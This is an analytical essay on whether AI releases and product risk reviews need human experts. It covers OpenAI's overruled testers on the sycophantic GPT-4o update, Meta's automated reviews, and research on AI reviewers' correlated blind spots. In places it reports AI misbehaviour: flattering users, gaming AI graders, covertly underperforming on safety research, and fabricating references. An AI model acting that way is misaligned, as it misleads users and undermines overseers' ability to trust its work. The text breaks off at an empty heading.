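The testers were designers who knew the Model Spec well and spent a lot of time with each new model. OpenAI informally calls their work "vibe checks". By OpenAI's account, some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

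Employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought the new version felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging app, to discuss this sycophancy.

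The two accounts conflict, but perhaps not completely. Staff may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without anyone recording it as a finding of the pre-launch tests. The employees were speaking months later, when the fault was well known, and OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague. If OpenAI is right, its experts noticed a fault they could not diagnose, but if the employees are right, the experts did diagnose it and the company's formal process failed to register their finding.

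Either way, the people deciding on the launch knew that some testers were uneasy. OpenAI says it had to choose whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. According to four employees, those users were also more likely to come back every day, which had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI later wrote that the launch "was the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed something its other measurements had missed. Of the five steps from fault to correction, the last clearly failed, because nobody with authority acted on the warning.

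Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers overruling the experts the biggest mistake of the episode, since their vibe checks are meant to catch what the other tests miss.

In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had also received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. The emails suggested roughly the same problem as the testers' doubts but came from a separate source, so together they were stronger evidence than either alone.

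The comparison with the previous version may also have misled testers. Soon after the launch, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. These included the March version, which OpenAI then restored instead of an earlier one to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. If the testers compared the new model with one that already flattered people, the difference could easily have seemed slight.

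### Whether a vague warning should stop a launch

OpenAI's decision was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that models that feel odd are common, and that it can be very hard to work out why they feel that way. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release. Nearly all seem to have looked good, and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure over a gut feeling.

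A rule that let every vague warning stop a launch would produce many false rejections. Suppose 5 of a company's 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and its testers feel that something is off in 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. If every such warning blocks a launch, the company stops 4 of the 5 faulty updates and 19 of the 95 sound ones. More than four in five warnings are false alarms, and the rule is worth having only if a false approval is more than 4.75 times as bad as a false rejection.

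Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases don't prove that the chatbot caused each crisis, and they don't show what the April update did, because it was live for only a few days and several versions of the chatbot flattered people. But they suggest how serious this kind of fault could be in a chatbot with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* cites people briefed on the decision, who said it was partly because the company found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

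OpenAI could also have taken the less drastic step of postponing the update, rather than rejecting it, to find out what was bothering the testers. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even if the testers had objected to all five, investigating for a week each time would have added only five weeks of delay in total. The testers could have picked out the conversations that felt wrong, and colleagues could have compared the old and new answers without knowing which was which. Once someone had identified flattery as the problem, writing a basic test for it should not have taken long.

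OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how this can work in a less serious case, in which its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%.

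Engineers later traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher when they mentioned the creatures. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to answers given without it. When employees tested the later GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. Holding back GPT-5.5 until it could be retrained would have been very expensive for such a minor problem.

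A tester who only feels that a model is off can't know whether the cause is a harmless quirk or something dangerous. A vague warning should therefore be enough to pause a launch for a few days, but not to cancel it. A rule allowing such pauses would need a time limit and a named person who decides what happens if the investigation finds nothing. Otherwise, testers might hesitate to mention small doubts because of the trouble they would cause.

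### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

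OpenAI did start to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model released that August, gives the main GPT-5 model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model trained this way can learn to score well without becoming more honest.

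Evidence from outside the company is therefore valuable. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possibly delusional beliefs.

OpenAI has also announced small changes more openly. Its *Model Release Notes* include a March 2026 update that only reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe". A voice update in June 2025 came with a list of known limitations, but many later updates to tone and style did not. Also in June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. Automated monitoring had detected a problem, which OpenAI corrected quickly, but only after release.

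It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept the promise about blocking. By November 2025, it had added tests on mental health and emotional reliance to its standard review before release. It released GPT-5.1 that month and later acknowledged that the model had scored lower on these tests than its successor, GPT-5.2. On mental health, the thinking version of GPT-5.1 scored 0.684 out of 1, compared with 0.915 for the thinking version of GPT-5.2. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases, so the lower score does not mean that about a third of GPT-5.1's ordinary answers were unsafe. But unless OpenAI says what score would block a launch, outsiders can't tell whether the tests could have blocked GPT-5.1.

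A release in August 2026 looks more like the decision of April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly worse than the previous ChatGPT model in simulated conversations about self-harm (0.901 compared with 0.967). OpenAI released it anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. This was better evidence than in 2025, when the trials had measured what users liked. But OpenAI again gave good results from live users more weight than a warning from another test, and a trial can easily miss rare kinds of conversation. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the results differed.

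The commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and shared a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. To Vima's *Ο Sam Altman σπεύδει να διορθώσει την κατεύθυνση της OpenAI* (2025) reports that Altman told employees in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include the one-click feedback that had contributed to the flattery, although Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst of its effects.

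By September 2026, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of its GPT-6 Astra model. But none of these documents describes a launch that OpenAI stopped because its expert testers felt something was off. Such a case might never become public, since a company has little reason to announce a product it decided not to release.

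## Meta's product risk review: experts replaced by software

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has far more decisions to review than OpenAI had with GPT-4o. It carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, a March 2026 post by Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product. With so many reviews, it is reasonable to ask whether an expert needs to look at every one, and since 2025 Meta has handed much of the work to software.

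### The earlier system

Before releasing a new feature, Meta reviewed whether it could violate people's privacy, harm minors or help spread misleading or toxic content. Humans did almost all of these reviews, and a feature could not launch until they approved it, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*. OpenAI's hands-on testers did not have this power to block a launch.

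US law required some of this. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, accused it of deceiving users about their control over their data. The FTC (2019) also announced a 20-year order on how the company makes privacy decisions.

Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), Meta must conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, and must record whether the product was approved, conditionally approved or rejected. It must write a longer statement for riskier projects, including completely new products, anything aimed at minors and anything that uses health, financial or biometric data. The statement must list safeguards that the company knew about but did not adopt, and explain why.

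The order's review requirement concerns personal information, so it did not oblige Meta to check features for misinformation. The passage on privacy reviews also does not require a person to do them. An independent assessor examines the whole privacy programme every two years. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021) listed greater use of automation among the first assessor's suggestions.

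The human system had many faults. In 2023 the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* quoted the assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, as finding that "substantial additional work" was needed. The FTC blacked out the details about privacy review, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers had missed risks or merely kept poor records. Meta (2024) replied that it had dealt with all the findings and that a later assessment supported the programme's design. In April, Meta was still asking a court to stop the FTC from reopening the case, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026).

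Skilled staff also approved things they should have stopped. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) points to internal rules that let Meta's chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

### A questionnaire and an instant decision

On 31 May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would have to confirm that it had met these requirements before launching. People would no longer review projects by default. The product team would decide which projects still needed human review, for example because they posed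 new risks.

The documents showed that Meta was considering automation even for sensitive subjects, including AI safety, risks to young people and the spread of violent or false content. Decisions about products for users in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, which might shield those users from some of the changes.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. Meta judges them on how quickly they launch products, and privacy is not the main criterion. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks. A former executive expected that launching products faster and with less opposition would create more risk, and a current employee close to the reviews called the plan "fairly irresponsible".

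Most of these critics were anonymous, and reviewers have an interest in keeping their jobs. But Krieger's argument about incentives doesn't depend on anyone's testimony. A team that wants to launch soon has a reason to describe its project as ordinary, even if nobody on the team lies.

Under the old arrangement, a launch needed the agreement of both the product team and a reviewer. Software that relies on the team's answers to a questionnaire is a weaker second check, because those answers will leave out any risk the team hasn't noticed. Messenger Kids, Meta's messaging app for children under 13, had a fault of this kind before the 2020 order. The company told parents that children could talk only to contacts they had approved. But according to the FTC, coding errors let some children into group chats and video calls with people their parents hadn't approved, and one error lasted from June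 2018 to July 2019. Engineers who believed the company's promise would have reported no problem in a questionnaire.

A human reviewer who read the same answers would probably have missed the errors too. Software might do better if it also reads the code. Protti writes that Meta's system now looks for gaps in code while engineers write it.

### What Meta says the software does

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. In an interview with the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" and accused NPR of mischaracterising the plan.

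Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but described a system in which people write rules in advance and software applies them. In his example, a new product would go through a set of rules for deleting data before a final human review. Anything the software flagged or the rules did not cover would go to a person.

This is better than asking a chatbot whether a product seems safe. If experts decide that every new feature must delete location data after 90 days, software can enforce that on the thousandth feature as strictly as on the first, while a tired reviewer may forget. The experts have still made the decision, only earlier. However, Sherman's example ended with a human review, and under the process in NPR's documents most projects would launch without one.

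By March 2026 Meta was describing a larger role for AI. Protti wrote that in most cases AI does "a first pass", while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and important problems. The goal was a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". Some of those processes were only paperwork, and little is lost if software does them. Experts had often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start.

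Protti does not say whether experts double-check every case or only a sample. If Meta does 30,000 reviews a year, experts would have to check 120 every working day to cover them all.

Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reported on 23 October that Meta was also cutting an unspecified number of jobs in its risk organisation. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number above 100 and quotes the company telling staff that "we don't need as many roles". Srivastava, in *Meta to replace manual reviews with automation in new restructuring move*, reports a memo in which Protti credited automation with "significant progress" in managing risk. The reviews may not have suffered if most of the lost jobs consisted of filling in forms, but the people who used to do the reviews are the ones best qualified to check the software's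 decisions.

### Who notices that a case is novel?

Sending routine cases to software and difficult ones to experts is a form of triage. Its weakness is that someone or something has to recognise a case as novel before an expert sees it, and recognising novelty is part of the expert's skill.

Suppose a company does 10,000 reviews a year, including 100 reviews of dangerous features. A sorting system labels 9,000 reviews as routine and sends the other 1,000 to experts, but it mislabels one in ten of the dangerous features as routine. Ten dangerous features then launch without an expert having seen them.

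This sorter labels one in ten dangerous features as routine, so the company's experts never review them. But 8,990 of the 9,000 cases the sorter labelled routine were harmless, so the company could truthfully report that the "routine" label is right 99.9% of the time.

Triage can still be worthwhile, because the experts now have a tenth as many cases and can spend more time on each. Suppose they caught 80% of the dangerous cases when they had to review everything.

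| Arrangement | Dangerous cases the experts see | Caught | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts review all 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Sorter first, experts as accurate as before | 90 | 72 | 28 |
| Sorter first, experts catch 95% with the extra time | 90 | 85.5 | 14.5 |

The sorter reduces missed dangers only if the extra time raises the experts' success rate from 80% to more than about 89%. If the company instead dismisses nine in ten experts, the rest have no more time per case than before, and the company misses 28 dangerous features instead of 20. So job cuts can remove the main safety benefit of triage even if the software works as planned.

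Rare dangers are hard to find by sampling, which limits how well Meta's audits of automated decisions can remedy the sorter's mistakes. If auditors pick 2% of the 9,000 routine cases at random, they read 180 files. The chance that none of the ten dangerous cases is among them is about 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Even if the sorter had mislabelled half of all dangerous cases, an audit of this size would miss all of them 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten, the auditors would have to read about 2,300 files, and they would still need to recognise the danger.

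Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily where mistakes would be worst, such as features for children, or by planting dangerous proposals to test the sorter. A company can also require a person to review every proposal in certain categories. The FTC's list of riskier projects could supply those categories, since it takes little judgement to see, for example, that a product uses health data.

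Fixed categories won't catch a danger that looks ordinary. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji describe how Meta's AI app published people's questions to its chatbot on a public feed, which many of them did not realise. Some had asked about a rash or a legal case. Posting to a feed is routine for a social network, but people were telling the chatbot things they would never have posted. This feature may not have gone through the automated process, but it shows how a familiar function can become dangerous in a new setting. Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, and a sorter that assesses each one alone will classify them all as routine.

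Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argue that a model trained on a company's past approvals will tend to approve what the company used to approve, including its mistakes. They also make a broader and less convincing claim, that AI can't identify new risks at all because it only repeats patterns from its training. That is too strong, given how many errors AI reviewers have found in unfamiliar scientific papers.

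### The comparison with content moderation

Meta is making a related change to content moderation, the work of deciding which posts break a platform's rules. In March 2026 the company said it would rely less on outside contractors for this work and more on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In June the Financial Times reported that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had already replaced about half of all human review requests. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises that report, says the share would reach nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

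Meta says that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and found 10% more real violations. If it did both, it is better than the moderators at telling violations from harmless posts, not just stricter.

A Meta insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews with other employees that the Guardian published on 25 November. These employees said that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, that some teams have lost a third or even half of their staff, and that users find it harder to get a wrong decision reversed. One said that even people who know someone at Meta struggle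 to reach anybody who can help.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human moderators make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than they do on the 90% of posts in major languages but 50% more on the other 10%. Overall, the AI makes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 times as many mistakes, or 13% fewer. Employees who handle complaints in the smaller languages would rightly say that moderation in those languages had become much worse.

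Results seem to vary by subject. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* cites Meta's earlier claim of over 60% fewer mistakes on adult sexual solicitation. If that was typical of the category, the gains elsewhere must have been smaller than average, or negative, though the figures come from different tests.

The employees also pointed out that AI acts much faster than people, so each fault reaches more users, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). Even with 13% fewer mistakes per decision, the total number of mistakes rises once the AI makes about 15% more decisions than people did.

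Infobae notes that the figures come from internal tests and that the published accounts don't define a mistake or list the languages Meta included. Meta had promised to put AI first only where it consistently beat existing methods in all tests, and an average can't show whether AI met that standard. Outsiders also can't easily tell how well appeals work. Repro Uncensored, a group that records online censorship, documented a reply in only 98 of 296 cases with a reported appeal, and could not tell whether a person wrote those replies. Its cases are not a random sample.

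In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed the possible benefits of AI. But they also urged the company to publish its test results and accept independent oversight.

### What nobody has measured

Meta does not appear to have published even an average error rate for its risk reviews. There are no public figures on how often the software labels a dangerous project as routine, what share of projects a person now examines, or what the company's audits have found, so it is impossible to say whether the new system is safer than the old one.

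The moderation figures can't substitute for data on risk reviews, because moderation mistakes are easier to detect. Meta can give the same thousand posts to people and to an AI and compare the answers, and users complain when it removes their posts by mistake. A mistaken risk review may cause harm months later, to people who don't know a review took place. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* cites a Reuters report that technical and security incidents rose by 40% during Meta's wider push to use AI, but that figure covers the whole company and doesn't show whether risk reviews contributed to the increase.

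Meta could run a fair test by giving old proposals, including some that later caused harm, to both the software and a group of experts who don't know the outcomes. The FTC's independent assessor is also well placed to investigate, at least on privacy. Meta must give the assessor a list of all its privacy decisions every quarter, and the assessor could draw a sample from it. The first assessment period ended in April 2021 and later ones last two years, so the period that began as the automation was spreading should end around April 2027. The assessor then has 60 days to finish the report.

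## What AI reviewers catch and miss compared with human experts

Researchers outside Meta have compared AI judgements with expert ones, mostly on exam questions, code and research papers. Their experiments measure things that a decision to release an AI model depends on, such as how often two AI models make the same mistake and how often experts reject work that software has passed. None of the experiments tests a release decision itself.

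### Why ten copies are not ten reviewers

A company can easily run ten AI reviewers instead of one, but if all ten are copies of one model, they have the same training and differ only through the randomness in how the model writes each answer. The extra reviews can catch errors that one copy overlooked, but not errors that the model lacks the knowledge to notice.

Suppose 100 releases each contain a serious fault. The model always misses 15 of the faults because it never learned the relevant facts, and it overlooks each of the other 85 one time in ten. A single copy therefore misses 23.5 faults on average. If any of ten copies can stop a release, together they catch almost all of the 85 but still miss the 15, and they have ten chances to raise a false alarm. If the company instead pairs one copy with a pharmacist who misses 40% of the faults, for reasons unrelated to the model's, together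 they miss an average of 23.5 × 0.4 = 9.4. Adding the pharmacist therefore catches more faults than adding nine copies, even though she misses more than the model when each works alone.

Using models from different companies should help, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one set of results, from 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In another, from 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

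Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so human experts would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. Faulty questions may also explain part of the agreement, because if the official answer is wrong, two good models will agree on the right one and both be marked wrong. Even so, the models' errors were clearly far from independent.

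The study also simulated hiring, with up to 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the agreement between models wasn't all error, but the other 19 employers' models would not reliably correct one model's underrating of an applicant.

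Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined what happens when one model marks another's work. They needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy, since two good models agree most of the time just by being right. Theirs extends an older measure called error consistency:

(observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

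Overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time overlap on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance. If they actually overlap on 91%, their score is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between independent and identical. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

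Nine AI judges marked written answers to questions from a set of 8,707, without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. The Llama model was the better of the two, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

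An AI judge tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself and to reject correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges therefore overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones. This is a problem for a developer that uses an older model to check a newer one.

Both studies found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more accurate. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are old, but the trend gives no reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

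### Work that passes the tests

AI reviewers can also share blind spots that human experts don't have. The best way to find these is to have experts review work that AI reviewers have already approved.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied expert review of computer code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. An AI agent writes a patch, meaning a proposed change to the code, and an automated grader runs tests on it. The grader is fixed software with no AI in it. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any other, without telling them who or what had written each one.

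METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were merely badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not solve the problem at all.

The maintainers were not perfectly consistent either. When METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, they accepted only 68%. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader's.

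The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. It also helped them, because METR told the maintainers to ignore the projects' usual requirement that a patch come with its own tests. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may well do better. The finding that maintainers notice problems the tests weren't written to check is likely to hold for longer.

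Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI found that tests taken from real software projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution rather than every correct one. This was rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers looked at rejected patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. OpenAI adds that such flaws in tests have recently become easier to detect.

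Code is a favourable case for AI because at least some of its faults show up when it runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work that are harder to score, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

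The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The most important result for review is that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that asks a model to choose between the model's own draft and an expert's may therefore lose the better one. This goes beyond the bias toward similar models that Goel and colleagues measured on exam questions, because here the models passed over better work by an expert. Epoch's graders might have been strict because they were judging software that could replace them, and the tasks came from a single organisation. But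 strict grading alone would not explain the large gap between the two leading models.

A model can also learn to produce what an AI grader rates highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this, whether or not the result is what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though it resembles what happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. A company also can't assume that an AI reviewer is performing as well as it can. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

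Benchmarks with human judges avoid some of these problems. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI agent's work on freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Experts' objections to AI work can therefore become outdated quickly, and a reviewer who relies on last year's impression of a model will make mistakes too.

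### What AI reviewers do well

The best evidence for AI reviewers comes from settings where they comment and people decide. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes the largest such study, a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference. An AI system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen peer reviews and privately sent the reviewers suggestions about vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Other automated checks filtered the suggestions before they were sent, and reviewers were free to ignore those they received.

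Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions in total. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average, and researchers who did not know which version was which found them more informative. Reviewers in the feedback group also had longer discussions with the papers' authors afterwards.

That is a real benefit at low cost, but the trial measured review quality, not whether the conference accepted better papers. A clear, polite and detailed review can still miss a fatal error. Nearly three quarters of the reviewers changed nothing, either because they disagreed with the feedback or were busy.

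*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The model caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's criticism to the human criticism 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports than it did.

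So the contractors in that experiment were useful mainly for rejecting false alarms. They were also probably less expert than the maintainers METR recruited, who knew their own projects well. A model may outperform a competent reviewer who is new to a project and still miss something that a maintainer would notice immediately.

False alarms matter more in daily work than in an experiment, because somebody has to read every comment. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied an AI review tool at a company. Developers resolved 73.8% of the tool's comments, which suggests that most were worth reading. But the average time to finish a proposed change rose from under six hours to more than eight. Most developers reported a minor improvement in code quality.

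AI reviewers seem to do best when the evidence of a fault is in the material they are given. A model can find a bug in a function, a vague sentence or a total that does not match its table by reading closely, and it does not get bored. This fits the finding that the best system caught most of the errors planted in psychology papers. Experts keep more of an advantage when a fault depends on something outside what the reviewer is given, such as how the rest of a program works, what a project's users need or whether a question was worth asking. AI reviewers catch more as models improve and as companies give them access to more material. A model that can search the whole program will miss fewer of the faults that METR's maintainers noticed.

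### How much of the credit belongs to people

If AI and human experts miss different things, combining them should work better than either alone. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested one combination in social science. Its AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose a research question, planned the analysis, wrote a paper and reviewed it.

In the unconstrained version, the agents also wrote the code that prepared the data and calculated the results, and each stage led automatically to the next. The constrained version limited AI to tasks that need reasoning and used fixed code for the data and statistics. It also required a person to approve the question, then the method for separating cause from coincidence, and then the finished paper.

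Three experts judged 100 runs of each version. They found at least one critical failure in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the constrained ones. The unconstrained version had an AI reviewer too, but it ran on the same model as the AI author. In 21 of the 72 failed runs the main problem was invented references or other fabrications, and in another 18 the text did not match the results, and checking for either takes patience more than exceptional skill.

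It is tempting to credit the people with the whole drop from 72% to 16%, especially given the paper's title. But the fixed code changed as well. Zhu and colleagues ran a further 80 trials to separate the two, with these failure rates:

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code for data and statistics | 45% | 70% |

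Human approval alone cut failures from 70% to 45%, while fixed code alone cut them to 35%. Adding human approval to fixed code cut failures by another 15 percentage points, but each condition had only 20 runs, so that difference is just three runs and could easily be luck.

Measured in percentage points, human involvement and fixed code each partly made up for the absence of the other. People prevented 25 points of failure when AI wrote the code, but only 15 when fixed code did the job. Zhu and colleagues tentatively suggest instead that the two measures complement each other, because removing both raised failures by 50 points, more than the 15 and 25 points from removing each separately.

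The scoring also favoured the version with human approval. If a person refused to approve a flawed study, the researchers counted that run as a success because nothing unreliable had got through, but the unconstrained version had no way to refuse. A person who rejected every study would therefore have a failure rate of zero.

The effect on the headline figure was probably large. The experts found that 35% of the constrained runs lacked a credible way of establishing cause and effect, yet only 16% counted as failures. So at least 19% of the runs had this flaw but were not counted as failures, presumably because a person had stopped them. If they had been counted, the comparison would be 72% against at least 35%. Preventing false approvals was the person's job and is still valuable, but the paper does not report how many sound studies the person turned away.

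Two smaller problems support the same conclusion. The experts were not told which version they were judging, but a file that ended with a person's refusal would have revealed it. The constrained version also included AI agents for the approval stages, which the other version lacked.

In one run, the system compared rural people with city dwellers before and after a Chinese rural health insurance scheme began, to estimate whether the scheme reduced inflammation. This comparison works only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, and a fixed statistical test run by software showed clearly that they were not. The AI reviewers at first played the problem down and suggested ways to repair the analysis, and only later treated it as fatal. The person, who had the power to block the paper, then refused to approve it.

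The constrained system helped most with population registers from China's Qing dynasty, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. For the UK Biobank, a medical dataset that appears in thousands of papers, they fell from 64% to 12%. Perhaps AI needs more supervision with unfamiliar material, which would matter for reviewing new kinds of AI model. This is weak evidence, though, because each version had only 25 runs per dataset.

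Fixed checks can also help without human supervision. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested AI agents that use tools under a written policy, and added code that blocks actions the policy forbids. With four such checks, a cheap model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks it completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. The checks don't run on a language model, so they aren't subject to its misunderstandings. But people have to decide which rules to write, and according to the paper, the checks also need auditing because a bad one will block legitimate actions.

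### How much people can read

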